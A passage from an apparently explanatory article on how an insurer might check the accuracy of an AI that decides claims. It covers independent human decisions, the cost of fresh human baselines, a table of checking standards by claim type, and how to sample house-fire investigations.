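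Giving the handlers a rival developer's model preserves some independence, but only to the extent that its errors differ from the AI's. It is better for handlers to record their own decision before seeing the AI's, then make a final one. This takes some extra time but gives the insurer both an unaided answer and a team answer. The insurer has to lock the first answer and should watch for handlers who put in less effort because they know they will see the AI's decision. Handlers who see the AI's answers all day may also lose skill or start to think like it, so a few people should still work entirely without it.

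### The price of another human baseline

New human baselines remain an option, but they get more expensive as tasks get longer. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours, they need 3,200 hours. At $300 an hour, that costs $960,000, not counting task design or abandoned attempts. At TasteVal's average cost per human attempt, 100 attempts would cost about $912,000.

The work also takes time. Ten specialists who each spent 32 hours a week on it would need ten weeks, and finding them could take longer. By then, a new model might solve nearly every task, and the baseline would be of little use for measuring further progress.

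The insurer's costs are lower because it already employs its handlers. At £25 an hour, the same 3,200 hours cost £80,000. The insurer can therefore afford a fresh baseline for work its handlers can do, but if it needs engineers to judge why a building collapsed, it will pay closer to the specialists' price.

### Which standard for which claim?

The insurer doesn't have to pick one standard for everything.

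| Work | Main standard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, dates and policy limits | A program that checks every claim | False or missing facts |
| Cracked windscreens and other simple claims | A random audit | Very rare errors |
| Refusals for fraud | Checks of the AI's evidence | Fraud that the AI didn't notice |
| Approvals | Thorough investigation of a random sample | Fraud that investigators can't detect |
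| Estimates of repair costs | The final bill | Inflated bills |
| Disputed house fires | Investigation of random claims and of disagreements with a rival model | Errors that everyone makes |

Old models and consistency checks don't appear in the table because they work better as alarms than as standards. They cost so little that the insurer can run both every week on every type of claim. If either result suddenly changes, management can investigate more of the affected claims.

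The insurer should spend the most money on house fires, because no cheap method settles who is right. If it can afford 500 fire investigations a year, it could choose 300 claims at random, which gives a fair estimate of the AI's error rate, and 200 from those where the AI and a rival model disagree, which should turn up more errors per investigation. It has to keep the two sets of results separate, because including the disagreements would make the AI's error rate look much higher than it is.
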